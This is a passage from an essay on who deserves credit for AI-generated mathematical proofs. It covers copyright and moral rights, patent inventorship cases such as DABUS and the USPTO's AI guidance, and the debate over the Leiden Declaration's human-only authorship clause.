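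The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003). Justice Scalia wrote that the "origin" of goods is whoever produced the physical objects for sale, and Dastar had produced its own videotapes. It would have been liable if it had bought the distributors' tapes and put its own label on them. He reasoned that if "origin" also meant whoever created the content, trademark law would require perpetual credit for works that copyright law had released to the public, and the careful restrictions in the Visual Artists Rights Act would be pointless.

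Scalia also doubted that anyone could work out whom to credit. A distributor of the film *Carmen Jones* might have to name the studio, the writer of the stage musical, the composer of the opera behind it and the novelist whose book inspired the opera. He compared this to a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". Mathematicians do a similar search whenever they compile a reference list. Their lists are imperfect, but an honest omission is less serious for them than a lawsuit is for a company.

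After *Dastar*, a person who put their own name on a public-domain proof and sold it in a book would not breach the "origin" provision, because their publisher produced the book. The same applies to someone who published an AI-generated proof as their own. A journal could retract the paper and a university could discipline its author without relying on copyright or trademark law.

Copyright can still help authors get credit indirectly. A copyright owner can require credit as a condition of licensing a work. For example, the license for Lean's main library requires people who redistribute its files to keep the notices in them. The Copyright Act also forbids removing an author's name from a work to enable or conceal infringement. These protections depend on a copyright, so they don't help the discoverer of a theorem.

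### Countries with moral rights

Many other countries give authors moral rights, which protect a creator's personal connection to a work and are separate from the right to profit from it. One is the right of attribution, the legal right to be named as the work's creator. In France this right never expires, and authors keep it even after they sell the copyright. In the United Kingdom, authors must assert the right before they can enforce it.

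In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, whether moral rights apply to an AI-generated proof "at all". They almost certainly don't apply to the proof itself, and AI is only part of the reason. Moral rights belong to the author of a work in the copyright sense, so they cover wording, not ideas. A French mathematician could insist on being named on her own article, but she could not use moral rights to make others name her whenever they used her theorem.

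The right of attribution in countries such as France and Germany protects a human creator, which is a further problem for the wording of an AI-generated proof. The UK allows copyright in computer-generated works, but its 1988 statute explicitly withholds the right of attribution from them. The person who arranged for a system to write a proof might therefore own the text in Britain without any right to be named as its author. The statute also withholds the right from computer programs, which could exclude a Lean file that a person wrote by hand.

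A mathematician who explains an AI's proof in her own words could claim attribution for the exposition, much as the nine mathematicians who explained the unit distance proof put their names on their paper. But she would have no legal right to be named as the discoverer.

### Plagiarism and infringement

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own, while infringement is using protected expression without permission or a legal excuse. Someone who copies a novel and puts a new name on it does both, which may be why people confuse them.

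Ho and Huang's lawsuit involved alleged plagiarism without copyright infringement. By their account, Shi-Hui Chang, a graduate student, left Ho's group for Allen Taflove's, obtained Huang's thesis, and published the model with Taflove without crediting Ho or Huang. A journal then rejected Ho's own paper because the topic had already been published. As C&RL News' *My unpublished research was scooped?* explains, the courts assumed the allegations were true for the purpose of their rulings, so they did not establish that anyone had committed misconduct. In a 2006 correction, Taflove expressed regret for omitting Huang's thesis and said he had not known of it.

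Even on Ho and Huang's version of events, the defendants had not infringed. The trial judge also rejected the other claims. The judge found no theft of ideas, because Ho and Huang could still use and publish their research, and no trade secret, because they had already published the model. The fraud claim failed because, the judge wrote, the defendants might have misled readers about who deserved credit but had not misled Ho and Huang. The plaintiffs said they had lost priority, which none of these laws protects.

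Copying can infringe copyright without being plagiarism. In 1979 *The Nation*, a magazine, printed quotations from the manuscript of President Gerald Ford's memoir before the book came out. The article attributed them to Ford, so it did not plagiarize him, but in 1985 the Supreme Court held that the magazine had infringed the copyright. The Court later explained in *Feist* that anyone could repeat the historical facts in the memoir, but not Ford's "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". Similarly, someone who posts a whole mathematics textbook online may infringe its copyright even if the author's name is on every page.

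Mathematicians can also lose credit when nobody has plagiarized their work or infringed a copyright. In May 2026 the mathematician John Baez, in a thread titled *AI and formalization*, pointed to a discussion about AI companies translating famous theorems into Lean. The worry was that the companies were denying mathematicians academic credit for doing this first, and producing files that people could not easily understand or learn from. A company that cites the original proof and writes its own code has not copied protected expression or hidden its source, but a mathematician who has spent two years on the same translation may no longer have a result to publish.

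## Who counts as an inventor in patent law

Inventorship in patent law depends on who conceived an idea, while authorship in copyright law depends on who expressed it. If an engineer thinks of a new hinge and describes it to her patent attorney, who writes every word of the application, the engineer is still the inventor. Credit for a theorem works in much the same way, since most of it goes to whoever found the proof, even if someone else wrote it up. Patent law is therefore a closer comparison than copyright law for a result that an AI system found.

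A US patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of the application. The application must name the inventors, even if they have already agreed to transfer the patent to an employer.

### Conception

Courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance for its examiners, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the inventor needs a particular solution to the problem, not just a goal or a research plan. The idea is complete when a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Carrying it out is called reduction to practice, and people who do only that are not inventors.

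The definition goes back to an 1890 patent treatise, and a federal appeals court applied it in a 1994 case about AZT, the first drug approved to treat HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using AZT against the virus and sent samples to government scientists, who tested it. Two generic drug makers argued that the government scientists were inventors too. The court disagreed on five of the six patents, because the tests had only confirmed an idea the company's scientists already had.

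### Joint inventors

Several people can conceive an invention together. Under *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a joint inventor must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality relative to the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining well-known ideas to the real inventors. The test includes reduction to practice because in some unpredictable fields nobody can have a definite idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds. Joint inventors don't have to work in the same place, contribute equally, or contribute to all of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers.

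The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) cites two cases on what makes someone an inventor. In one, VerHoef was designing a dog harness and realized that he had to connect a cord to the dog's toes, and Lamb suggested how to do it. VerHoef could not be the sole inventor because Lamb had solved the problem that VerHoef recognized. In the other, two researchers discovered that some human tumors carry a protein that holds back the immune system. They did not think of the cancer treatment in the patent, but the court held that they were joint inventors because the treatment was built on their discovery.

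Joint inventorship is valuable because each inventor owns a share of the entire patent and can use the invention without paying the others, unless the inventors agree otherwise.

### DABUS

Two months after Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture made by his machine, he applied for two US patents, on a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". He named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor of both. On the line for the inventor's last name, he wrote that AI had generated the invention. He also signed the inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf and filed a document transferring its rights to himself. Thaler said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. The Patent Office did not dispute this, so the courts took it as given.

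The Office rejected the applications, and Thaler lost in court. In the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Stark wrote that there was no need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention, because the text of the statute was enough to decide the question. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute ordinarily means a human being. The Act also requires an inventor to swear that "such individual believes himself or herself" to be the original inventor, and it does not include "itself".

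This is a firmer basis than the one in Thaler's copyright case, where the judges had to infer the meaning of "author" from provisions about widows, signatures and the like. The decision also reaches further, because the Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole country and no other appeals court is likely to disagree with it.

Thaler pointed out that another section of the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that "whoever" can include companies. Stark replied that the same section makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including its definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation. Stark called this speculative and said it could not override the text. South Africa had granted patents naming DABUS, but its patent office was not interpreting US law. The Supreme Court declined to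 hear the case in 2023.

The Federal Circuit had already held that companies and governments cannot be inventors either. Patent law therefore has no equivalent of the work-made-for-hire rule, which can make a company the legal author of a text. OpenAI is the only listed author of its unit distance manuscript, but a patent application would have to name people as inventors.

Thaler also lost in Britain, where the UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that an inventor must be a natural person. Thaler had argued that owning DABUS entitled him to the patents, much as his lawyer argued in the copyright case that the owner of a cow owns her calf. The court replied that an invention is not tangible property that can pass to a machine's owner in this way. British law therefore doesn't allow a patent on an invention with no human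 inventor, although it does allow copyright in a computer-generated picture with no human author.

### The Patent Office's guidance on AI

*Thaler v. Vidal* left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO said they can if they contribute significantly to every claim. It told examiners to apply the *Pannu* conditions even when only one person was involved. A person might qualify by wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution, or by designing or training an AI system to solve a specific problem. Giving the system a problem, owning it or overseeing it was not enough. The Office acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, and attributed the exclusion of AI to the wording of the statute.

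The USPTO withdrew this guidance in November 2025, under a new director. It now applies the *Pannu* conditions only to collaborations among humans, and it compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. A person who works alone with AI must meet the ordinary test for conception. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to the new administration, since both versions rely on the same court decisions, and they say examiners have been told to be more favorable to applicants.

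Read literally, though, the 2025 guidance is stricter in that it requires a person to have conceived the whole invention. Under the 2024 guidance, someone who got half of an idea from an AI system could qualify by making a significant contribution. The Office softens the new requirement by noting that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others". It cites an 1853 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse was still an inventor even though he had consulted books and scientists about the telegraph.

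It is unclear how far that principle extends. Morse used other people's knowledge to reach his own solution. The Federal Circuit held in 2010 that a person who receives a complete invention from someone else does not become its inventor by understanding it. The cases about humans suggest that reading an AI system's complete solution should not count as conceiving it. If it did, almost every AI-generated invention would have a human inventor, and the requirement would have little effect.

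The 2025 guidance was still current in November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which summarizes an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The guidance does not bind courts, which had not yet ruled on its approach.

### A chemist and a compound

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that blocks an enzyme and survives in the stomach. She gives those requirements to a model, which supplies the full structure of a new compound and a method of making it. She follows the method, tests the compound and finds that it works.

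The chemist did not conceive this compound. To conceive a chemical compound, a person must have both its structure and a working method of making it, and she got both from the model. Her requirements were a research goal, and her laboratory work was reduction to practice. If a colleague had sent her the same structure and method, the colleague would be the sole inventor.

Her best argument is that chemistry is unpredictable, so nobody had a definite idea of the compound until her experiment succeeded. Under the 2024 guidance, a successful experiment on an AI system's output could sometimes make a person an inventor. But she followed the model's instructions and they worked, so this helps her much less than if the model's method had failed and she had worked out another.

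She could be an inventor if the story were slightly different. If the compound breaks down in the blood and she realizes that replacing one group of atoms would stabilize it, she has conceived the modified compound. The case is harder if she picks one of 200 compounds the model offers. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that someone who can explain why one option works and the others don't has, in substance, described the invention as the law requires. That seems generous, because a good referee can explain why a proof works without having found it.

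In the original story no human conceived the compound, so nobody can validly patent it. The model cannot be named as an inventor "even if AI makes a patentable contribution" (Crowell & Moring, *Who Invented That?*, 2026), and the chemist cannot truthfully swear that she believes she is the inventor. The model's owner has no right to a patent either. The 2024 guidance required applicants to cancel or amend any claim to which no human had contributed significantly. The Office has withdrawn it, but the statute still requires an inventor. Once the chemist publishes the structure, patent law lets anyone make the compound.

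She might name herself as the inventor anyway. The Office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an examiner would probably not question it. But if she later sues a competitor for copying the compound, the competitor might obtain her exchanges with the model and use them to challenge the patent. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, expects challengers to argue that patents are invalid because no person conceived the invention. They would need clear and convincing evidence, so a chemist might be safer if she had kept poor records. She could instead keep the compound as a trade secret, but that would not stop a competitor from buying the drug and analyzing it.

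### Why theorems are different

Nobody can patent the unit distance theorem, whoever found it. The Patent Act covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and the Supreme Court has held that abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, are not patentable. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), it rejected a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the patent would in practice have covered the algorithm itself. But practical applications of mathematics can be patented. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber that used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mold. MIT held a patent on the RSA encryption method but not on the number theory behind it.

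Courts have therefore never had to decide who conceived a theorem for patent purposes, and the conception test would fit theorems imperfectly. The Burroughs Wellcome scientists could conceive their invention before anyone knew it would work, but a mathematician with a definite idea of a theorem and no proof has only a conjecture. Mathematicians do give credit for conjectures. Patent law would give Erdős nothing for posing the unit distance problem, but his name is still attached to the conjecture even though it was false.

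Like a copyright, a patent is a property right, and some of the reasons for limiting it to humans depend on that. In 2024 the Patent Office wanted to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". Credit for a theorem doesn't raise that concern, because anyone may use the theorem whether a person or a model discovered it. The argument from the word "individual" doesn't apply to credit either, because mathematicians can decide whom or what to credit.

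### What credit could borrow

Mathematicians could still borrow patent law's test of who had the decisive idea. According to OpenAI's account of the unit distance proof, its staff chose the collection of problems, checked the answer and rewrote the argument, but none of them conceived the construction. Sébastien Bubeck's view that the whole company achieved the result would not satisfy the test either, because the 2024 guidance counted building a model only if it was designed to solve a specific problem, and OpenAI's was general-purpose. A patent examiner who applied the test to this proof would find no human inventor, and could not name the person closest to the model instead.

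Patent law also penalizes people who name the wrong inventors. In the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2026), Fortress, a fencing company, lost two patents on cable railings because it had left out a joint inventor. The cables in its prototype twisted when workers tightened them, and Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, who worked for a Chinese quality-control firm, suggested a solution. The patents named only Fortress's owner and one of its employees.

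A patent owner can usually correct such a mistake. Fortress found Lin and added him, but nobody could find Huang, who had left his job in 2016. The statute lets a court correct a patent only after giving notice to everyone concerned, so the court could not add Huang. Fortress argued that naming one true inventor was enough. Judge Lourie disagreed, writing that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all," and the judges held that the patents were invalid.

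Lawyers quickly applied the decision to AI, although the case did not involve it. 商傳媒 reports a warning that a single claim without a human inventor could act as a "poison pill" and invalidate a whole patent. That goes further than the decision, because Fortress had omitted a real person, whereas a patent with one AI-generated claim may already name every human who invented anything in it.

A proof is no less correct when the paper names the wrong people, so a journal cannot invalidate the theorem, though it could correct the list of authors or retract the paper. It would be more practical to borrow the record that IPWatchdog recommends for inventors, which is a statement, written at the time, that names a person and a date, describes the solution and not just the goal, and explains what the AI system did and did not contribute. Prompts and model output can support such a statement, but they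 mainly show that someone used a system, not who had the idea.

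## The arguments over crediting mathematical results to humans only

In June 2026, 16 researchers proposed that mathematicians credit results only to humans. The proposal is one clause of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which more than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July. Some mathematicians support most of the declaration but doubt this clause, because no human found proofs such as the unit distance proof.

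### What the declaration proposes

The declaration grew out of a conference in Leiden, the Netherlands, in September 2025. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists attended, and a smaller group then spent eight months writing the text. One of the values they want to preserve is that each result has specific authors, who take credit for discovering it and responsibility for its correctness.

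In the disputed clause, the authors ask mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". They want credit and responsibility for results to stay with human mathematicians and not go to automated systems. They add that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

Other clauses make human authors alone responsible for the correctness of a published result and for complete and accurate citations, even if they used AI. Because AI systems often fail to cite their sources, authors should, under these clauses, look for the work that made a result possible and say so in the paper if they cannot trace it. They should also include a section disclosing the software they used.

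It is unclear how much the authorship clause forbids. It might mean only that journals should not list an AI system as an author. Or it might mean that nobody should credit an AI system with finding a proof, or even that a human must get the credit for every proof. In their paper explaining the unit distance proof, Alon and colleagues listed only humans as authors but wrote that an OpenAI model had found the theorem. This fits the narrowest reading but conflicts with the broader ones.

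The International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Ulrike Tillmann, who has since become the IMU's president-elect, writes on the declaration's website that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavour". The University of Oxford reports that the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics research center in Cambridge, also endorsed it. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, is one of the declaration's authors and the main public defender of its authorship clause. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris (2026) reports from the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, endorsed the declaration too.

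The signatures are weak evidence of support for that clause, because people could sign without agreeing with every recommendation. Harris assumes that most signatories agreed with the declaration "for the most part". As of July 31, none had listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation. Harris deduces from this that the tech industry is hostile to the declaration. That may be true, but employees may also be reluctant to sign a public statement that criticizes their employers.

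The authors have not jointly explained which reading of the clause they intended. In August, Harris asked critics in *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026) to give the authors a break while they debated how to respond. No joint reply appears to have followed by early December.

### Rules that already exclude AI authors

Harris says most journals already seem to accept only human authors. His main example is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computer scientists. He quotes its criteria for authors at length in *Quick clarification on authorship*.

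Under those criteria, every listed author must be an identifiable human who has made a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work, helped draft or revise the manuscript, and taken full responsibility for all of its content. The ACM accepts pen names if it knows how to contact the author, but not anonymous or collective authors. People who contributed less can appear in the acknowledgments. Adding a colleague's name as a favor breaks the rules, and so does leaving out someone who qualifies.

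OpenAI's unit distance manuscript, which lists only the company as its author, would not meet these criteria. On August 1 the company released ten more AI-generated results, some of them in theoretical computer science. Harris points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of them in an ACM journal.

Those humans would not need to find the proofs themselves. Someone might make a substantial contribution to "some components" of the work by turning a model's argument into a readable paper, or by working out how it relates to earlier results. If nobody made such a contribution, the paper would have no eligible author, just as a compound that a model designed alone has no inventor to name on a patent.

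The ACM's criteria determine who can be listed as an author. Those authors can still write that an AI system found the main argument, so the criteria are a good precedent for keeping AI systems off the author list, but not for denying that these systems discover anything.

### Who can answer for errors

Supporters of human-only credit argue that credit for a paper should go to whoever answers for its mistakes, and that only humans can do so. A mathematician who publishes a false theorem can explain what went wrong, retract the paper and lose some of her reputation. A reader who responded to *Quick clarification on authorship* argued that accountability is meaningful only if it can make a difference, and that it makes none to software running on a server.

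Harris makes a similar point with the Bhopal disaster in India. After toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank, courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the deaths and injuries, and nobody suggested that the tank was at fault.

The comparison shows that blaming a machine is pointless. People can still say that a proof came from a model without holding the model responsible for it, just as nobody denied that the gas came from the tank.

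Mathematicians also credit people who can no longer take responsibility for their work. Euclid gets credit for his proof that there are infinitely many primes, although he cannot correct it. The ACM lets an author who dies before publication stay listed if the estate or next of kin agrees. In both cases the credit records what someone did, and other people deal with any errors.

Another reader suggested listing an AI system as a co-author without giving it any responsibility, since each human author already answers for the whole paper. But the system's name would then mean something different from the other names in the author list, so a sentence in the introduction about what the system did would be clearer.

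AI-generated proofs contain errors that someone must take responsibility for. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Whoever makes that comparison will have to take responsibility for its accuracy.

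### Intention and the falling blocks

Harris also argues that only something that intends to be an author can be one. In his example, a pile of blocks falls over and happens to spell out a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, but the pile is not the proof's author. He asks whether an AI system has intentions and, if so, why it would intend to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer.

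The example is persuasive partly because the blocks succeed by luck and would almost certainly spell nonsense if they fell again. OpenAI's models have produced correct proofs of many different statements. A closer comparison would be blocks that spelled out a correct proof of nearly any theorem someone wrote on the floor beneath them. Most people would still hesitate to call the blocks an author, but they would want to know what was producing the proofs, and they would not credit the person who wrote down the theorems.

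The person who knocked over the original pile of blocks is a problem for human-only credit. They did not intend to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and did not prove it. If the blocks lack the right intention, it does not follow that any human had it. Harris's argument would exclude the machine as an author without giving anyone else a claim to the result.

Intention is a reasonable requirement for a listed author, because an author agrees to answer for a paper, but it is a less reasonable requirement for a discoverer. In a story Bill Gasarch tells, two professors let their student publish a theorem they had found. They discovered the theorem even though they never intended to be its authors.

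### Human work that AI does not cite

The declaration objects that AI systems learn from a vast published literature and often use it without proper citation. Crediting a model with a theorem may then hide the people whose ideas the model combined. The complaint is serious because a mathematician who loses citations may lose a grant or a job as a result.

Timothy Gowers won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and was one of the nine who commented on the unit distance proof. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he points out that human mathematicians also train themselves on other people's articles, whose writers are usually delighted by this. He favors efforts to credit the ideas an AI system may have used, but expects such credit to matter less as mathematicians stop thinking of results as belonging to individuals.

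Bachman goes further in *The Leiden Declaration*, suggesting that proven mathematics is a product of humanity as a whole and that human contributors may have to lose some credit so that progress can be faster. But mathematicians have long made progress while citing one another, and progress might slow if people expect to lose credit. In a September comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warned that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

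The weakness in the argument from uncited work is that mathematicians normally credit earlier work through citation, not authorship. Andrew Wiles used many other people's theorems to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and he cited those people without making them co-authors. A dispute over one of OpenAI's August results shows that citation and authorship are separate forms of credit.

### The soficity dispute

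The result concerns groups, which are collections of things that combine according to certain rules. For example, the rotations of a cube form a group because one rotation followed by another is again a rotation. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest explains that a group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as desired. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model constructed one that is not.

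The proof depends on earlier work by Gábor Kun, a researcher at the institute, and by Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that includes the institute, says the proof "relies crucially" on that work. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces the key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade.

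Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the two papers showed that humans had not reached a stalemate. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper itself to attribute the ideas, and blamed the company's publicity for ignoring them. Thom, whose work the proof used, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a more serious accusation about another of the ten results, an improved limit on how densely balls can fill a space with many dimensions. Miller said the proof included an argument that was presented as original, although he and a collaborator had published it in 2016, and that this pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It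 promised small updates and revised the paper on August 6.

Listing a human author would not have resolved either complaint. If an OpenAI employee had been listed as the sole author of the soficity paper, OpenAI would still have overlooked Kun and Thom in its announcement, and readers might have believed that the employee had found the proof. If the company had given Kun and Thom full credit from the beginning, mathematicians would still have to decide whom or what to credit for combining the ideas. So someone can accept the declaration's clause on attribution and reject its clause on authorship, as Gowers very nearly does.

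Reference works have started to record both AI and human contributions. The reference list in Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* gives "OpenAI" as the author of the original result. It also lists several papers in which humans have since extended it, including one by Kun and Thom and another by Thom and a different co-author.

Thom has also asked whether OpenAI trained the model on his private ChatGPT sessions. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the relevant work before publication and that nobody had accessed specific user data, but Thom considers the answer misleading. If the model learned an unpublished idea from those sessions, Thom would have a claim to part of the discovery, not just to a citation. Outsiders cannot easily check this because OpenAI controls the records of its training data.

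### Authorship as a political choice

Harris considers his own argument about intention irrelevant. He sees authorship as a fairly recent social convention, so he thinks mathematicians must decide who or what counts as an author through politics and their own values, not logic alone, and he wants them to choose humans.

Particle physicists have already had to make such decisions. Harris cites the historian Peter Galison's account of how teams on large experiments wrote their own rules. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, and that its engineers would also be authors of the first one. The team published this policy years before it had any measurements. In 1994 another team at Fermilab, near Chicago, required its authors to work at least 12 hours a week on activities related to the experiment.

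These examples show that a research community can adopt an authorship rule that suits how it works, even if many listed authors had little to do with a particular finding. The physicists did not list the detector as an author. But their rules fit poorly with the declaration's aim of crediting each result to the specific people who discovered it. They are closer to Sébastien Bubeck's view that the unit distance result belongs to everyone at OpenAI.

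The political argument is strong for deciding who is listed as an author. If journals announce that "author" means a human who contributed to a paper and answers for it, nobody is misled when they list only humans. The argument is much weaker for deciding who made a discovery. Mathematicians could vote to credit a particular person with the unit distance construction, but the vote would not change whether that person found it.

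Even for the author list, calling the choice political does not show which choice is best. Mathematicians could just as well vote to admit AI systems. They would need to compare the consequences, and the declaration names some. It warns that mathematicians without access to AI will be at a disadvantage in hiring and funding, and that companies will come to influence which problems people work on. Keeping AI systems off author lists would do little about either problem, since a person with privileged access to a model could still publish its results under her own name.

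### Results with nothing left to claim

Gowers attended the Leiden conference and agrees with almost all of the declaration's recommendations to individual mathematicians, but had not signed it by July 31. He asks readers to imagine an AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and translates its proofs into a formal language, so that nobody seriously doubts them. There would then be "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". He then supposes that AI systems could also explain the proofs well. Mathematicians would know that the results were correct and could learn why, even though no human had solved the problems.

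Gowers would be sad to lose the pleasure of struggling with a problem for months and finally solving it. But he doubts that this pleasure, which very few people experience, is a good enough reason to resist a future without it. He suggests that theorems without mathematicians' names attached might be no more troubling than stars not named after astronomers.

He is more afraid that mathematical culture will die out. He imagines a pandemic that kills only mathematicians, so that the literature survives but nobody knows what to do with it. Something similar could happen more slowly if AI systems solve so many problems that people stop spending years learning the subject.

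To prevent this, Gowers would give more credit for understanding and explaining results. Suppose Person A gets a correct solution to an important problem from an AI system with one prompt, and Person B works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it. Gowers thinks B should get "the lion's share of the credit". He compares this credit to the gratitude people feel toward someone who writes a beautiful textbook.

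The Riemann Hypothesis has since become a real example of why such explanations matter. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on November 20 that he and the company's Claude model had proved it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day two organizations that support Lean and its library certified that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Mathematicians then had good grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still needed to work out why the argument succeeds, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

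Whoever explains this proof will deserve a great deal of credit for the explanation, but not for proving the theorem. If mathematicians treated the two kinds of credit as the same, Person B would get credit for a discovery B did not make. Gowers avoids this by describing B's credit as slightly different in kind from the credit mathematicians now get for talent and insight. Hiring committees could reward both kinds, as they could have before AI.

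Gowers recognizes that his proposal would face a difficulty if AI systems eventually explained mathematics better than people do. A future version of ChatGPT might ask about a reader's background and taste and then write the ideal textbook for that person. People would then stop getting credit for explaining mathematics for the same reason they would stop getting credit for proving theorems.

Gowers was unsure what the authorship clause meant and said that no human should get credit for solving the unit distance problem. Harris summarizes him as thinking that AI should be eligible to be an author, which goes further than what Gowers wrote, since he did not say that the model should be a listed author. Someone can believe that a result has no human discoverer without wanting to list a machine as the paper's author.

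Thomas Hales, who used extensive computer calculations to prove the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, has also declined to sign. Hales told Harris at the Philadelphia congress that the authorship clause was one of his reasons and, like Gowers, cited the unit distance result. Harris presents both as believing that an AI system is that result's legitimate author. Harris overstated Gowers's position, which is a reason for some caution about his brief report of the conversation with Hales.

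### Responsibility without credit

OpenAI addressed the authorship clause in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* when it announced its ten results on August 1. The company expresses respect for those who signed the declaration but argues that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about. It says that claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent "both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". OpenAI also says that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

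Harris calls this a blatant contradiction of the declaration. He quotes another, unnamed author of the declaration, who called it "very clever and extremely political" to take "all responsibility and no credit". He also ran the statement through an AI-text detector, which flagged the sentence about misrepresentation. Harris doesn't say whether the detector is reliable, and whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence doesn't affect whether it is right.

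OpenAI's point about misrepresentation is correct if "authorship" means having found the proof, but not if it means being a listed author. A paper can list the people who wrote and checked it and also state that a model found the argument. OpenAI could have done this for its August results without misleading anyone.

A person can take responsibility for work without taking credit for it. An engineer who certifies that another firm's bridge is safe will be held responsible if it collapses, but does not claim to have designed it. People who check an AI system's proof can likewise take responsibility for it without claiming to have written it.

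It is harder to say whether OpenAI accepted enough responsibility. In its August statement, it took responsibility for correctness, but the declaration also holds human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations. The complaints about the soficity and sphere-packing results concerned credit for earlier work, not the correctness of the proofs. A company could keep its promise about correctness and still treat Kun, Thom and Miller unfairly. However, OpenAI revised the paper within a week, so in practice it also accepted some responsibility for attribution.

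It also matters that a company, not a person, made the promise. If a listed author makes a serious error, colleagues know whom to ask and may trust that person less afterward, whereas the employee who approved an OpenAI manuscript may be anonymous or may have left. The ACM's ban on collective authorship avoids this problem. But a company has money and staff and can fix mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three manuscripts in October.

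OpenAI also gave up less credit than the unnamed author suggests. It declined to name human discoverers, but it attributed the arguments to "our system" and published them in its own announcement of what the next Astra model could do. Good publicity for the model also benefits the company that sells it. A reader of *Quick clarification on authorship* asked whether AI companies that want credit for the good effects of their software would also accept liability for the bad ones. Accepting liability carries fairly little risk in mathematics, because a false theorem that experts catch early rarely injures anyone.

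### Disclosure and concealment

Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva took a different approach from OpenAI's when they published five results in July about Banach spaces, which are spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), they report that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated the key ideas and proofs. Four of the proofs were essentially correct and mostly needed better writing. The fifth had the right structure but left important parts incomplete, so they had to reorganize it and fill in the details.

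The two are the listed authors and take responsibility for the mathematics. They state plainly what the model did, name the people who proposed the problems and post the model's original output online. They think authorship must stay with people who understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it. This is close to the declaration's position, but they credit the model with finding the proofs.

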